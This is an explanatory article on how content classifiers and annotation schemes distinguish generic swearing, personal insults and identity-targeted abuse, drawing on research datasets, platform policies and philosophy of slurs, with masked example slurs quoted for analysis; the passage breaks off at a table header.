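# Generic profanity and identity-targeted abuse: how the difference is labelled and why content classifiers confuse the two

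## What swearing, insult and identity-targeted abuse are, and how classifiers are scored

Content moderation means deciding which posts, comments and messages an online service should remove, hide or label. On large services, much of the first sorting is done by a classifier, a program that assigns a text to a category or gives it a score for one. Swearing makes this sorting difficult because people can use the same word to vent frustration, insult a person or attack a whole group. Most rules treat these uses very differently, so a filter that only matches words will get many cases wrong.

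People use the same swear word for different purposes. For *Why Swear?*, Holgate, Cachola and colleagues (2018) had crowd workers label the purpose of every swear word in 7,800 tweets by US users. The workers labelled the f-word aggressive in 246 of 856 uses (29%), sh** in 59 of 1,304 (5%) and b*tch in 296 of 512 (58%). Even b*tch would be a poor sign of aggression, since about four in ten of its uses were not labelled aggressive.

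### Terms

Profanity means swear words and curses, whatever their purpose. Untargeted swearing is profanity aimed at nobody, used to add emphasis, express frustration or be funny. *Introducing CAD* (Vidgen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2021) presents a dataset of about 25,000 Reddit entries labelled for abuse. It gives "I've had a right bloody day of it" as an example of neutral text.

A personal insult attacks an individual for reasons other than membership of a protected group. The target may be in the conversation or outside it. Vidgen and colleagues require only that the text identify the person by name, username or status (e.g. "the president").

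A protected characteristic is an attribute, such as ethnicity, religion, gender or sexual orientation, that a law or policy forbids attacking people for. The attributes listed vary between laws and policies. The nearest equivalent in CAD is a list of identities that covers religion, race, ethnicity, gender, sexuality, nationality, disability and class, and allows others to be added.

Identity-targeted abuse attacks a group, or a person as a member of it, because of a protected characteristic. Many researchers call roughly the same thing "hate speech". *Towards generalisable hate speech detection* (Yin and Zubiaga, 2021), a survey of the field, defines hate speech as speech that directly attacks, or promotes hate towards, a group or one of its members over actual or perceived identity. The word "perceived" means that the definition also covers abuse of a Sikh whom the speaker mistakes for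 a Muslim. People disagree about the category's limits, but its central cases are clear enough for it to be usable.

A slur is a word conventionally used to disparage members of a particular group, but its presence does not prove an attack. Vidgen and colleagues label non-hateful slurs separately. This label covers reclaimed slurs, which members of the group use in a friendly, neutral or proud sense, and slurs that people mention to object to prejudice.

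### Six example sentences

Most cases can be sorted by whether the text contains swearing and whom, if anyone, it attacks. The grid below shows the combinations, with invented sentences as examples.

| | Attacks nobody | Attacks one person | Attacks a group |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Swear word or slur** | Printer sentence: "F*** this printer, it has jammed again." Reclaimed slur: "My wife and I are proud old d*kes." | Profane insult: "Dan, you are a useless a***hole." | Profane attack: "Immigrants are f***ing thieves, all of them." |
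| **Neither** | Ordinary talk | Clean insult: "Dan, you are the stupidest man in this office." | Clean attack: "Immigrants are thieves, all of them." |

The two sentences about immigrants differ by one word, which doesn't change who is being attacked. The example with the reclaimed slur is harder to classify. It names a group and contains a word found on many block lists, but it belongs with the printer example because it doesn't demean anyone. Here the words "my wife and I" show that the speaker is a member of the group. Real posts often lack such a clue, and the same slur from a hostile stranger would belong in the right-hand column.

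This grid builds on an older one in *Understanding Abuse* (Waseem, Davidson and colleagues, 2017), which sorts abusive language by whether it targets an individual or a generalised group, and by whether it is explicit or implicit. Explicitness overlaps with swearing but is not the same thing. The clean attack above is explicit even though it contains no swear word. In one of the paper's implicit examples, a complaint that the country has become a haven for terrorists ends "Send them all back home", and the reader has to infer that "them" means an ethnic group. The scheme covers only abuse, so it has no cell for the printer example.

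### How common swearing is, and what people use it for

*Cursing in English on Twitter* (2014) drew on about 51 million tweets from about 14 million users. About one tweet in thirteen contained at least one swear word, and swear words made up 1.15% of all words, roughly double their share of everyday speech. Seven words accounted for about 90% of the swearing. One of them was a form of a racial slur, so counts of "swearing" mix general profanity with words about groups.

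People swear far less elsewhere on the web than on Twitter. Monash Lens' _201 ways to say 'f*ck'_ reports a 2025 study of 1.7 billion words from sources such as news sites, blogs and institutional pages, excluding social media. Vulgar words made up 0.036% of the American text, about a thirtieth of the Twitter rate. The two studies used different word lists, so the ratio is only a rough guide, but the setting surely explains part of such a large gap. Even in this more formal material, between 12% and 13.3% of the Americans used at least one vulgar word.

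How much people swear also depends on their audience. The University of Eastern Finland's *People swear on social media more with acquaintances than with friends* describes a study of Twitter networks from 2006 to 2023, covering nearly half a million people in Australia, Britain and the United States. They used the f-word more with acquaintances than with close friends, and rarely in networks of fewer than 15 people. Earlier surveys had suggested that people swear more with close friends, but surveys may be unreliable here because people are embarrassed to admit swearing.

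Holgate and colleagues sorted 8,524 swear words into six categories by purpose. The most common purpose was emphasis (29.8%), as in "a good a** day", followed by expressing emotion (24.8%), swearing merely as a manner of speaking (17.0%) and aggression (15.2%). Another 8.2% were not vulgar, for example film titles and names, and 4.7% signalled membership of a social group. This last purpose resembles the solidarity and rapport that Monash Lens lists among the benefits of swearing.

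So most swearing in this sample attacked nobody. The sample was limited to tweets that contained a word from a fixed list, written by Americans who had answered a survey. The aggression label covers harm to "the person or group the tweet is about", so it doesn't separate personal insult from identity-targeted abuse. The labellers also found friendly in-group uses hard to recognise. Where the final label was group identity, 17% of the individual ratings were for aggression.

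### How a text classifier is made

The simplest filter is a list of banned words. Yin and Zubiaga note that such filters can deal with profanity but miss the nuances of hate. This overstates how well they handle profanity, given that the Finnish team had to search for more than 2,300 spellings of the f-word alone.

The usual alternative is supervised learning, which Jurafsky and Martin (2026) explain in their textbook *Speech and Language Processing*. Developers collect texts, people label each one, and a program learns from the labelled examples how to label new texts. The labellers follow an annotation scheme, which is a set of labels, definitions and instructions. Labelling practice varies a lot. Holgate and colleagues collected seven crowd workers' judgements on each swear word and took the most common answer. For CAD, two annotators with four weeks' training labelled every entry in the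 context of its conversation, then discussed each disagreement with an expert.

The program then fits a model to the labels. Logistic regression is among the simplest, and lecture slides from Vassar College (2025) break it into three steps: learn weights, predict a probability, apply a threshold. Each feature of the text, such as the presence of a word, has a weight. The model multiplies the features *x* by their weights *w*, adds a constant *b*, and squeezes the total into a probability between 0 and 1:

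P(abuse | text) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*w* · *x* + *b*)))

In an invented example, the constant is −2, a swear word adds 1.5, the word "immigrants" adds 1.2 and "thieves" adds nothing. The profane attack then scores 0.67, the printer sentence 0.38 and the clean attack 0.31. With a threshold of 0.5, the model flags only the profane attack. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 catches the clean attack but also flags the printer sentence. Any threshold low enough to catch the clean attack will do this, because the printer sentence scores higher. Only different weights or better features could fix that. Neural networks use much richer representations of text than word weights, but they also commonly produce a score and apply a threshold to it.

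Developers choose the threshold to suit their purpose. Saylor Academy's *Accuracy, Recall, Precision, and Related Metrics* notes that they often do so to favour one measure of success over another. They should make such choices on a development set and keep a separate test set of data not used to build the model. Yin and Zubiaga point out that this assumes the test texts, and all future texts, come from the same distribution as the training texts. A good test score is therefore evidence of good results only on similar texts.

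### Scoring, and the two errors

A confusion matrix counts, for each true label (the one people gave), how many texts received each predicted label. The invented matrix below covers 1,000 test posts and three classes. "Offensive" means rude, insulting or profane text that the labellers judged not to be hateful. The limits of this category vary between datasets.

| True label | Predicted identity-targeted abuse | Predicted offensive | Predicted neither | Total |
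|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Identity-targeted abuse** | 30 | 15 | 5 | 50 |
| **Offensive** | 20 | 160 | 20 | 200 |
| **Neither** | 10 | 30 | 710 | 750 |

The classifier got 900 of the 1,000 posts right, an accuracy of 90%. But accuracy is a poor measure of how well a classifier handles the rare class. Vidgen and colleagues cite an estimate that abuse may make up as little as 0.1% of English-language social media. If so, a program that never flagged anything would be 99.9% accurate.

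Precision is the share of flagged texts that belong to the category. The classifier flagged 60 posts as identity-targeted abuse (30 + 20 + 10) and was right about 30, so its precision is 0.50. Recall is the share of texts in the category that the classifier flags. It flagged 30 of the 50 posts that were identity-targeted abuse, so its recall is 0.60.

Low precision harms the people whose posts are wrongly flagged. The classifier flagged 20 posts in the "offensive" row as identity-targeted abuse, although the people who wrote them had only sworn or been rude to someone. Malmasi and Zampieri (2018), in *Challenges in Discriminating Profanity from Hate Speech*, give the example of someone cursing at high prices, and argue that filtering all offensive language may be undesirable because so much informal conversation contains it. When a post is wrongly flagged for a reclaimed slur, the person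 penalised is a member of the group the rule is meant to protect.

Low recall also harms people. Of the 50 attacks on groups, the classifier labelled 5 as harmless and 15 as merely offensive. Yin and Zubiaga observe that a hateful post has already done damage by the time someone takes it down. A mislabelled attack can be harder to notice than one passed as harmless, because the post does receive a label. Bluesky, a social network similar to Twitter, has a moderation service whose public labels include "rude", "intolerant" and "threat". *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026) studies these three. If the service labelled the profanity-free attack on immigrants "rude", its records would show rudeness instead of intolerance, and any rule that applied only to "intolerant" posts would miss it.

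Several measures summarise these results in one number. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR / (P + R), and is closer to the lower of the two. In the matrix, F1 is 0.55 for identity-targeted abuse, 0.79 for the offensive class and 0.96 for the "neither" class. The macro-averaged F1 is the plain average of the three, 0.76. It gives small and large classes equal weight, but a fairly high average can still hide a weak result on the class that matters most. F1 for a single class also doesn't show whether false positives or false negatives are more common.

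Average precision doesn't require a threshold. It ranks all texts by score, takes the precision at each rank where a true member of the category appears, and averages those values. If a test set's three attacks rank 1st, 3rd and 6th, the precisions are 1/1, 2/3 and 3/6, and the average is 0.72. A random ranking scores roughly the category's share of the data, so 0.30 would be worse than chance if half the posts were abusive, but far better than chance if one in a thousand were.

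All these measures assume the human labels are correct, so it matters how much the labellers agree. Raw agreement can be misleading because some of it happens by chance. Suppose two people each mark 10% of posts as abusive and agree on 88% of all posts. If they labelled at random at those rates, they would still agree on 82% (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). Cohen's kappa divides their agreement above chance by the maximum possible above chance: (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance, and it can be used when different people label different posts. Holgate and colleagues reached an alpha of 0.506, which they call moderate, when labelling six functions of swearing.

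Annotators often disagree about what counts as abuse. Vidgen and colleagues list earlier datasets with kappas of 0.17 for hate speech in text, 0.37 for offence and 0.54 for hate. Waseem and colleagues suspect that cyberbullying is easier to label because annotators can picture a victim and ask whether the words would hurt, which is harder to do for a generalised group. They compare 93% agreement on cyberbullying with kappas of about 0.60 to 0.80 for harassment, offensive language and hate speech. The 93% looks like a raw percentage, though, whereas kappa corrects for chance agreement, so the real gap may be smaller. Poor labels also distort classifiers' error counts. In a study of prejudice against East Asia that Vidgen and colleagues cite, 27% of the classifier's apparent errors came from annotation mistakes.

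## What makes an insult an attack on a group

Much of the disagreement over how to define hate speech is about how to distinguish it from insult. Under most definitions, a text is hate speech if it attacks someone for belonging to a protected group. An attack on any other ground is a personal insult.

Neither condition requires swearing. "Immigrants are thieves, all of them" meets both without a swear word, while "F*** this printer" contains one and meets neither. A swear word may make it more likely that a message is an attack, but it doesn't show what the attack is based on unless the word itself names a group, as slurs do.

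*To Jev or Not* (Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos, 2026), a study of classifiers, turns the conditions into separate questions. For three of its four datasets, a text counts as hateful only if it targets people for a covered identity and conveys abuse. For one of these, HateCheck, both answers must concern the same target. Otherwise "My Muslim neighbours are lovely, but Dan is an idiot" might count as hateful, since it is about a protected group and abuses somebody.

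Their fourth dataset, Dynamic, consists of texts that people wrote to fool classifiers, and it needs a longer rule. The hostility must be intentional, and praise for a hateful organisation counts as hate even if the text names no victim. So the two conditions cover the central cases, but not everything that researchers have labelled as hate.

### How the definitions are worded

Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues (2017), in *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language*, produced one of the first datasets to separate hate speech from merely offensive language. They defined hate speech as language that expresses hatred towards a targeted group or is meant to demean, humiliate or insult its members. They told their labellers that no single word, however offensive, was enough to make a tweet hate speech.

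Two later datasets use similar definitions. *HATECHECK* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020), a set of 3,728 short test cases for classifiers, defines hate speech as abuse of a protected group, or of its members "for being a part of that group". *HATEDAY* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a set of 240,000 labelled tweets from a single day in 2022, classes a tweet as hateful if it promotes violence, or if it directly attacks, abuses or threatens people over a characteristic they are perceived to have. It classes other insults, threats and swearing as "offensive".

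Outside research, the United Nations' *Understanding hate speech* gives a broad definition for the organisation's own work, and Meta's *Hateful conduct* policy sets the rule for Facebook, Instagram and Threads. The table compares all five.

| Definition | What counts as an attack | Which grounds count |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson and colleagues | Hatred, or intent to demean, humiliate or insult | Membership of a "targeted group", with no list |
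| Röttger and colleagues (HateCheck) | Abuse | Age, disability, gender identity, familial status, pregnancy, race, national or ethnic origin, religion, sex, sexual orientation |
| Tonneau and colleagues (HateDay) | Promoting violence, or a direct attack, abuse or threat | A perceived characteristic, with gender and race as examples |
| United Nations | An attack, or pejorative or discriminatory language | Religion, ethnicity, nationality, race, colour, descent, gender "or other identity factor" |
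| Meta | A list of attacks in two tiers of severity | Race, ethnicity, national origin, disability, religion, caste, sexual orientation, sex, gender identity, serious disease; age only alongside another of these |

Only Meta mentions swearing in its rule against hate, as one form of attack. It bans "targeted cursing", such as the f-word followed by the name of a protected group, in the same tier as insults about stupidity or dishonesty that contain no swear words.

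The UN's definition has the lowest threshold, since it requires only pejorative language. The UN notes that this definition isn't a legal one and is broader than the incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence that international human rights law prohibits. Criminal law can require much more. Under the Combatting Hate Act, which Canada's Parliament passed, an offence is not hate-motivated "solely because it discredits, humiliates, hurts or offends". For Davidson and colleagues, an intent to humiliate members of a group is enough. The two are only loosely comparable, because the Canadian provision concerns the motive for a crime, not the content of a post.

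Small differences in definitions can change how a simple sentence is labelled. Meta protects immigrants only from its more severe tier of attacks, which includes comparing people to insects or calling them murderers. Allegations of "basic criminality" are in the lower tier, so on a plain reading Meta allows "Immigrants are thieves, all of them", with or without a swear word, but forbids the same sentence about Mexicans. Reviewers might still remove the sentence about immigrants, because the policy lets Meta treat some words as proxies for a protected characteristic. HateCheck includes immigrants among its protected groups, under national origin, so the sentence would be hateful under its definition.

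Meta also permits some posts that meet both conditions. It allows certain gender-based cursing after a romantic break-up. It also allows people to allege mental illness on the basis of gender or sexual orientation, but not on the basis of religion or race. It cites political and religious debate as the reason for allowing these allegations. A classifier that had learned only the two conditions would wrongly flag posts covered by these policy exceptions.

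### Hard cases

An insult to one person is identity-targeted abuse if it is based on that person's group identity. "Dan, you are as stupid as every other Pole" qualifies because it insults Dan for his nationality. All five definitions cover individual members of a group as well as the group itself. The "attacks one person" column of the earlier grid therefore holds only personal insults that are not based on group identity.

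A text can name a group while insulting someone for something else. For example, "My Muslim landlord is a crook who kept my deposit" insults the landlord over the deposit, and the complaint would be the same without the word "Muslim." Under Paschalides and colleagues' instructions for HateCheck, mentioning an identity is not enough to make an insult an attack on a group, so this would be a personal insult. But a reader may fairly wonder why the writer mentioned the landlord's religion. The definition behind MHS, another of their datasets, gives particular weight to labelling a group unnecessarily, although Paschalides and colleagues didn't make this a requirement in their own rule. If the writer added "they're all like that," the insult would clearly extend to Muslims as a group.

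Most definitions do not count criticism of a religion or a country as an attack on its people. Meta distinguishes people from "concepts or institutions", and the UN excludes speech about states, public officials, religious leaders and tenets of faith. The distinction can be hard to draw in practice, and Meta may still remove attacks on beliefs when they are likely to contribute to imminent harm to believers. The more severe tier of Meta's policy also excludes attacks on less than half of a group, so it would cover "Catholics are murderers" but not "A few Catholics are murderers".

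Researchers disagree more sharply about whether attacks on people for their politics or work are hateful. Tonneau and colleagues give "Greens are vermin" as an example of a hateful tweet, and occupation is one of their rarer target categories. HateCheck labels "Artists are parasites to our society" and "Death to all capitalists" non-hateful. "Vermin" and "parasites" are much the same insult, so the labels differ only because the two sources count different grounds. Meta covers occupation only when a post also refers to a protected characteristic. The UN's "other identity factor" could perhaps include party supporters.

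HateCheck's definition leaves out political groups, so a classifier that followed it perfectly would miss most of the hateful tweets in HateDay's German sample, where political targets account for as much as 66% of them. HateCheck, Meta and the UN all include religion even though people can choose it, so the fact that people choose their politics is not enough reason to leave parties out.

Definitions also differ on whether abuse of majority groups counts. Dynamic excludes attacks on people solely for being men, white or heterosexual. It would therefore exclude "I f*cking hate white people", which Davidson and colleagues cite from earlier research as an example of a pattern for finding hate. The exclusion makes sense if the purpose is to protect disadvantaged groups, which Davidson and colleagues describe as the consensus view. HateCheck's definition instead follows anti-discrimination law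 and lists characteristics that everyone has, such as race and sex. However, its test cases cover only seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. A good score on HateCheck is therefore little evidence of how a classifier handles abuse of white people or men.

Finally, an insult can dehumanise a person without referring to a group. "Dan is a cockroach" is harsher than many insults to groups, but it is still a personal insult. HateCheck labels even "I will hurt you" non-hateful. A non-hateful label doesn't make a post acceptable. Meta's *Bullying and harassment* policy protects private individuals from comparisons to vermin, filth or disease. It also protects private adults from targeted cursing, but only if they report it themselves. So "Dan, you are a useless a***hole" can stay up unless Dan reports it, and a classifier can't tell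 from the text whether he will.

### Directed or generalised, explicit or implicit

Waseem and colleagues developed their typology to sort out labels that researchers were using inconsistently. Some messages that one 2016 dataset labelled as hate speech were only derogatory or offensive under two other schemes. Waseem and colleagues argued that most of the differences between tasks such as detecting cyberbullying and detecting hate speech can be reduced to two questions.

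The earlier grid classifies abuse by whether it is directed at a specific target or generalised to a whole category of people, and by whether it is explicit or implicit. A target is specific if the writer names it, tags it or addresses it with a pronoun. The difference between explicit and implicit abuse has been compared to that between a word's literal meaning and its associations.

Implicit abuse often contains nothing that a word list would catch. Waseem and colleagues' example of directed implicit abuse is the apparent compliment "you're intelligence is so breathtaking!!!!!!", a sarcastic reply to a beauty contestant's poor answer. Their generalised examples include "Gas the skypes", where the name of a video-calling service stands in for a slur against Jews. Annotators who don't know the code will probably miss it, and Waseem and colleagues recommend using domain experts to annotate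 such material.

The typology records who is attacked but not why. Its cell for directed, explicit abuse contains both "You're a sad little f*ck" and a tweet that uses several slurs to tell a user to go back across the border. Only the second is identity-targeted abuse. A dataset that used the typology's two questions would need a third, about the reason for the attack, to separate personal insults from attacks on an individual's ethnicity.

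### Whether offence can settle the matter

Researchers often treat hate as the far end of a scale of offensiveness. Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Talat (2024), in *Subjective Isms*, argue that this is a mistake. By "isms" they mean racism, sexism and similar prejudices. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Isms rest on stereotypes about groups.
2. Stereotypes are shared beliefs that belong to a culture, even though individuals hold them.
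3. Whether a statement draws on a stereotype is therefore a question about the culture and period it comes from, and the answer doesn't depend on who is reading.
4. Offence is a feeling of outrage or disgust. It varies from person to person, and only the person who has it knows how strong it is.
5. So a reader's offence, or lack of it, cannot settle whether a statement is racist or sexist.

Cercas Curry and colleagues support the second premise by pointing out that researchers can catalogue a society's gender stereotypes, and that people know these stereotypes even if they don't believe them. For the fourth, they note that an American is more likely than a European to be offended by the burning of the US flag. A statement can also be prejudiced without causing offence. Many readers may find "Women need to be protected" kind, but Cercas Curry and colleagues think it implies that women are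 inferior. They call hate and offence "orthogonal", meaning that the two differ in scope, content and purpose, not that they are statistically unrelated. Hateful posts presumably offend more people than harmless ones.

If Cercas Curry and colleagues are right, disagreement between annotators doesn't show that racism is a matter of opinion. Annotators may differ in how offended they feel, lack the experience to recognise a prejudice, or be reluctant to apply the label to a view they share. Cercas Curry and colleagues cite a study that found white annotators far less competent than Black annotators at identifying anti-Black racism. They recommend separate labels for offence and hate, and annotators with relevant experience or expertise. They would also ask annotators whether a text refers to a stereotype about a group, not how it makes them feel.

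The stereotype question is the weakest part of the proposal. "I hate immigrants" is one of the plainest hateful sentences in HateCheck, but it contains no obvious stereotype. Cercas Curry and colleagues object to the claim that women's bodies are more aesthetically pleasing, which is a stereotype but hardly an attack on anyone. Their question would therefore miss the first sentence and flag the second, contrary to the two-condition test. The case against relying on offence doesn't depend on their question, because both conditions concern what the text does and why, which a reader can judge without feeling offended.

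It is harder to decide whose cultural norms should determine whether an insult attacks a group. Cercas Curry and colleagues accept that norms have unclear boundaries and change over time, and that it is probably impossible to find annotators who can recognise every instance. A platform with users in many countries can't rely on the norms of just one culture.

### Written rules and personal judgement

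*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) starts from the opposite view, that people have different but valid beliefs about what is hateful and no objective truth decides between them. The paper cites research in which LGBTQ+ people and young adults were more likely than others to rate random comments as toxic. In another study it cites, people in eight countries differed widely on the harm of sexually explicit language but agreed that support for mass murder was very harmful. Giving each text a single label hides the fact that people disagree much more on some judgements than on others.

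Labelling can be descriptive or prescriptive. In descriptive annotation, annotators give their own judgements and their differences are kept, much as in a survey. Developers can then model how particular groups would react to a post, or train a classifier on the spread of opinion instead of one "correct" label. In prescriptive annotation, annotators set their own views aside and apply a written rule, so disagreement means that someone has made a mistake or that the rule has a gap.

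Each approach has drawbacks. A representative survey of opinion needs dozens or even hundreds of annotators per text, and most datasets have only a few. It can also be impossible to tell sincere disagreement from a careless click. A prescriptive scheme needs long guidelines, people with the training and time to use them, and a decision about whose view to write down, which can exclude minorities. Its advantage is that outsiders can read the rule and object to it.

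Röttger and colleagues tested the difference on 200 tweets from Davidson and colleagues' dataset. They split 60 annotators at random into three groups of 20, and each group labelled every tweet as hateful or not. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance agreement as Cohen's kappa does but works for more than two people.

| What the annotators received | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
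|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| A question about criteria and a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| A question about criteria and detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Giving labellers the short definition worked no better than asking for their personal feelings. A paragraph of definition may be too little to help. This may partly explain why two earlier studies cited by Waseem and colleagues disagree, with one favouring detailed guidelines and the other finding that they didn't make non-experts more reliable. Davidson and colleagues' original labellers had only a definition and a paragraph of explanation, which is a reason to be cautious about their labels.

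High agreement doesn't prove that a rule is good, because people can apply a bad rule consistently. Agreement also depends on the material. HateCheck's annotators reached a kappa of 0.93, but on sentences written to have clear answers. In Tonneau and colleagues' study, the three annotators assigned to each tweet all agreed on 93.4% of tweets, after training on detailed guidelines. Under 2% of tweets in any of the study's samples were hateful, so much of that agreement was on easy cases.

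For content moderation, the prescriptive approach seems the better fit because a platform has to apply the same rule to everyone. *On the Challenges of Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2023) also chooses it, and suggests a looser definition where the aim is to collect opinions. Cercas Curry and colleagues' position is largely compatible with this approach, even though they criticise Röttger and colleagues for treating hate as subjective. Both teams would give moderators a written standard, but they disagree about whether it can be correct or is only one reasonable choice among several.

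Even when a rule is good, it can be hard to check afterwards how annotators applied it. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that annotators rarely record which guideline they applied to each text. If someone labels the remark about the Muslim landlord hateful, the dataset usually won't show whether they saw an attack on Muslims or just reacted to the word "crook".

### How far datasets differ

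*Web(er) of Hate* (Wang, Caines and Hutchings, 2025) surveyed 135 datasets in 36 languages. Of these, 23 (17%) had no reported definition, 71 (53%) used an earlier definition, and 41 (30%) had their own. Only 60% specified the basis of the hate, such as an identity or group affiliation, and 36% referred to intent. The survey included datasets of offensive language and cyberbullying, where one wouldn't always expect a protected ground. Still, many classifiers have probably learned from labels that annotators could assign without considering why someone was attacked.

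Wang and colleagues don't think a universal definition would fix this. They borrow the sociologist Max Weber's "ideal type", a deliberately simplified model that emphasizes what the observer considers important. On this view, every definition of hate speech leaves something out, and dataset creators should explain their choices instead of aiming for completeness. An earlier survey they discuss argued for shared frameworks and benchmarks. Some common ground would make results easier to compare, but it wouldn't settle whether Greens belong on the list.

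Definitions also change after the labelling is done. Wang and colleagues mention that Meta and X have revised their rules on transphobic speech. An earlier version of Meta's policy also listed "thieves" among the severe allegations from which it protected immigrants, so a post calling them thieves would have broken the rules then, though the current text seems to allow it. A classifier trained on labels from that period would need new labels to follow the current policy.

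## Slurs, reclaimed slurs and gendered insults

An annotator usually has to find an attack and work out the reason for it before labelling a text as identity-targeted abuse. A slur alone seems to show the reason. *Mean and Nasty Talk*, a philosophy paper, contrasts words such as "jerk" and "creep", which people apply to someone because of his behaviour or looks, with group slurs, which they apply to anyone in the group. Calling Dan a jerk is a complaint about Dan, whereas calling him by an ethnic slur disparages everyone who shares his ethnicity, even if the speaker has only Dan in mind.

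A slur can derogate a group even if none of its members are around to take offence. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pejorative Language* gives the example of a racial slur for African Americans used at a Ku Klux Klan rally.

Yet people use many of these words as general insults. Players of online games shout homophobic slurs at opponents whose sexuality they know nothing about, and men call other men b*tches. A labelling scheme with one category for swearing and another for group abuse has no obvious place for these uses. Where they belong depends partly on what makes a slur derogatory, which philosophers and linguists disagree about.

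### Meaning, prohibition or affiliation

The philosopher Christopher Hom argues that a slur's derogation is part of its meaning. Nunberg (2016), in *The Social Life of Slurs*, quotes his analysis of a slur for Chinese people, which says roughly that the target ought to face higher college admission standards, exclusion from management and so on, because of stereotyped traits, all because he is Chinese. Racist institutions determine this meaning, so the speaker's own opinions don't change it. In a simpler version by Hom and May, the slur means that someone deserves a negative moral evaluation just for being Chinese. Nobody deserves that, so the slur is never true of anyone.

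Denials are a problem for this account. "There are no [slur]s in the class" is offensive, but on Hom and May's view it is true. Nunberg repeats a sharper example, in which a concentration camp commandant, using a slur for Jews, tells a war crimes tribunal that he never killed any. If the slur applies to nobody, he hasn't lied. Hom and May respond to the first example by saying that using a term implies that it applies to someone. That seems too strong, since a parent can say that there are no monsters in the closet without believing in monsters.

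Anderson and Lepore instead argue that slurs offend because they are prohibited. Uttering one breaks a taboo whatever the speaker means, which would explain why a slur can offend even when it is quoted or used in a denial. Nunberg objects that only a handful of slurs are this toxic, and that people began to treat them that way in the late twentieth century because they already found them offensive. If the taboo came first, "redskin" would have become a slur only when people objected to it in the 1970s. Prohibition also fails to distinguish slurs from swear words, which polite speakers avoid too. Lepore later argued in *Inflammatory Language* that the offence comes from negative associations that only some uses of a slur trigger.

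Nunberg thinks a slur means the same as the ordinary name for the group, so for him "The Krauts won the cup" means the same as "The Germans won the cup". He writes that "slurs are derogative because they're the words that racists use". By choosing such a word over the expected one, a speaker sides with people who look down on the group. He compares this to a university dean who said that scholars who neglect research "ain't gonna get tenure", borrowing the speech of plain folk to suggest that the point was obvious.

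This explains how a slur can insult people even when the speaker means well. Many supporters of the Washington Redskins football team regarded the name as a tribute to Native American bravery, while opponents heard the racism of old Westerns in it. Nunberg thinks both sides understood the word's meaning but disagreed about the attitudes of the people it came from.

The philosopher Timothy Williamson had already rejected a similar explanation. He argued that people who called Germans "Boche" were insulting them much more directly than by presenting themselves as members of an anti-German group. Nunberg answers that telling someone you belong with the people who despise him is quite direct. This seems right for an insult to someone's face, though perhaps less so for a slur that a speaker mutters when alone.

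### A homophobic slur shouted at a heterosexual gamer

Suppose a player shouts "f*ggot" at a heterosexual opponent who has just beaten him. On Hom and May's account, the player has said that his opponent deserves contempt for being gay. This is wrong about both the opponent's sexuality and what gay people deserve. The second error insults gay people whoever the target is, even if the player has nothing against them.

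On the prohibition account, he has broken a taboo regardless of his opponent's sexuality. A moderator would have a reason to remove the word, but no particular reason to record it as abuse of a group rather than as foul language. A friend who quoted the shout to complain about it would have broken the same taboo, perhaps less seriously.

On Nunberg's account, the answer depends on which group's word the player has borrowed. If it is still the word of people who despise gay men, he has sided with them, and any gay player listening can hear that. He might reply that among gamers the word just means an annoying opponent. A word can take on a new meaning within a group, but the reply is hard to accept while people still use the same word against gay men. Using a slur for fun doesn't make it harmless either. Nunberg cites fieldwork in a white American suburb where people, particularly men, bonded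 over racist jokes much as they did over bathroom jokes.

The shout is therefore an attack on gay people under the meaning account and, in most circumstances, under the affiliation account. Many definitions of hate speech fit it less well. Even those that cover perceived identity may not apply, because the player may know that his opponent is straight. An annotation scheme should specify whether a slur used as an all-purpose insult counts, because annotators can reasonably read the usual wording either way.

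Reclaimed slurs pose a problem for all three accounts. If contempt is part of the meaning, the reclaimed word must have gained a second meaning. The prohibition account needs an exemption for members of the group. Nunberg says that the word keeps its hostile associations when its targets use it ironically, and that the irony depends on those associations. This would help explain why outsiders can't safely use the word, since it may sound like the original insult coming from them.

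### Whether b*tch is a slur against women

Nunberg thinks English has few if any slurs for women as a class. His test is the sentence "What else could you expect from a ___?", said of someone who has behaved badly. A speaker who fills the gap with a racial slur blames the person's race, while one who uses "bitch" blames that particular woman's character. Nunberg makes an exception for a strain of hip-hop in which "bitch" and "ho" refer to women in general. Elsewhere, he suggests, misogyny is common, but misogynists don't form a self-conscious group that would want its own word for women. *Mean and Nasty Talk* likewise lists "hag" with "jerk" and "creep" rather than with the group slurs.

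"B*tch" is also often used without referring to a woman, as when people b*tch about the weather or say "son of a b*tch" in surprise.

But the test shows only that "b*tch" doesn't mean "woman". Nunberg himself says such words name faults that people think women are especially prone to. An insult can condemn one woman and still hold her to a standard that men don't have to meet. And when someone tells a man to stop being a b*tch, the insult works largely by likening him to a woman, which insults him only if being like a woman is shameful. In this use, the word resembles the homophobic slur shouted at the gamer.

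There is a good case for treating "b*tch" as a gendered insult that is sometimes identity-targeted abuse, rather than as a slur that always is. A racial slur requires only that the target belong to the group, whereas "b*tch" usually also criticises the person. Annotators therefore have to judge each use, and a labelling scheme that mentions only hate and offence may not help them much. Davidson and colleagues' labellers tended to label sexist language as offensive rather than hateful.

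### How EDOS labels gendered insults

A scheme made for sexism can be more precise. In *SemEval-2023 Task 10*, Kirk, Yin and colleagues (2023) present one called Explainable Detection of Online Sexism (EDOS), along with the results of a competition to build classifiers for it. They took 20,000 comments, half from Reddit and half from Gab, a social network popular with the far right. Nineteen trained annotators, all women, labelled the comments using written guidelines, with three to each comment, and experts settled disagreements.

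EDOS defines sexist content as abuse of women based on their gender, alone or combined with another identity. Annotators first decide whether a comment is sexist, then assign each sexist comment to one of four categories (threats, derogation, animosity and prejudiced discussion) and one of 11 narrower types. Gendered insults can appear in any of the rows below.

| EDOS label | Example from Kirk and colleagues | Share of sexist comments |
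|---|---|---|
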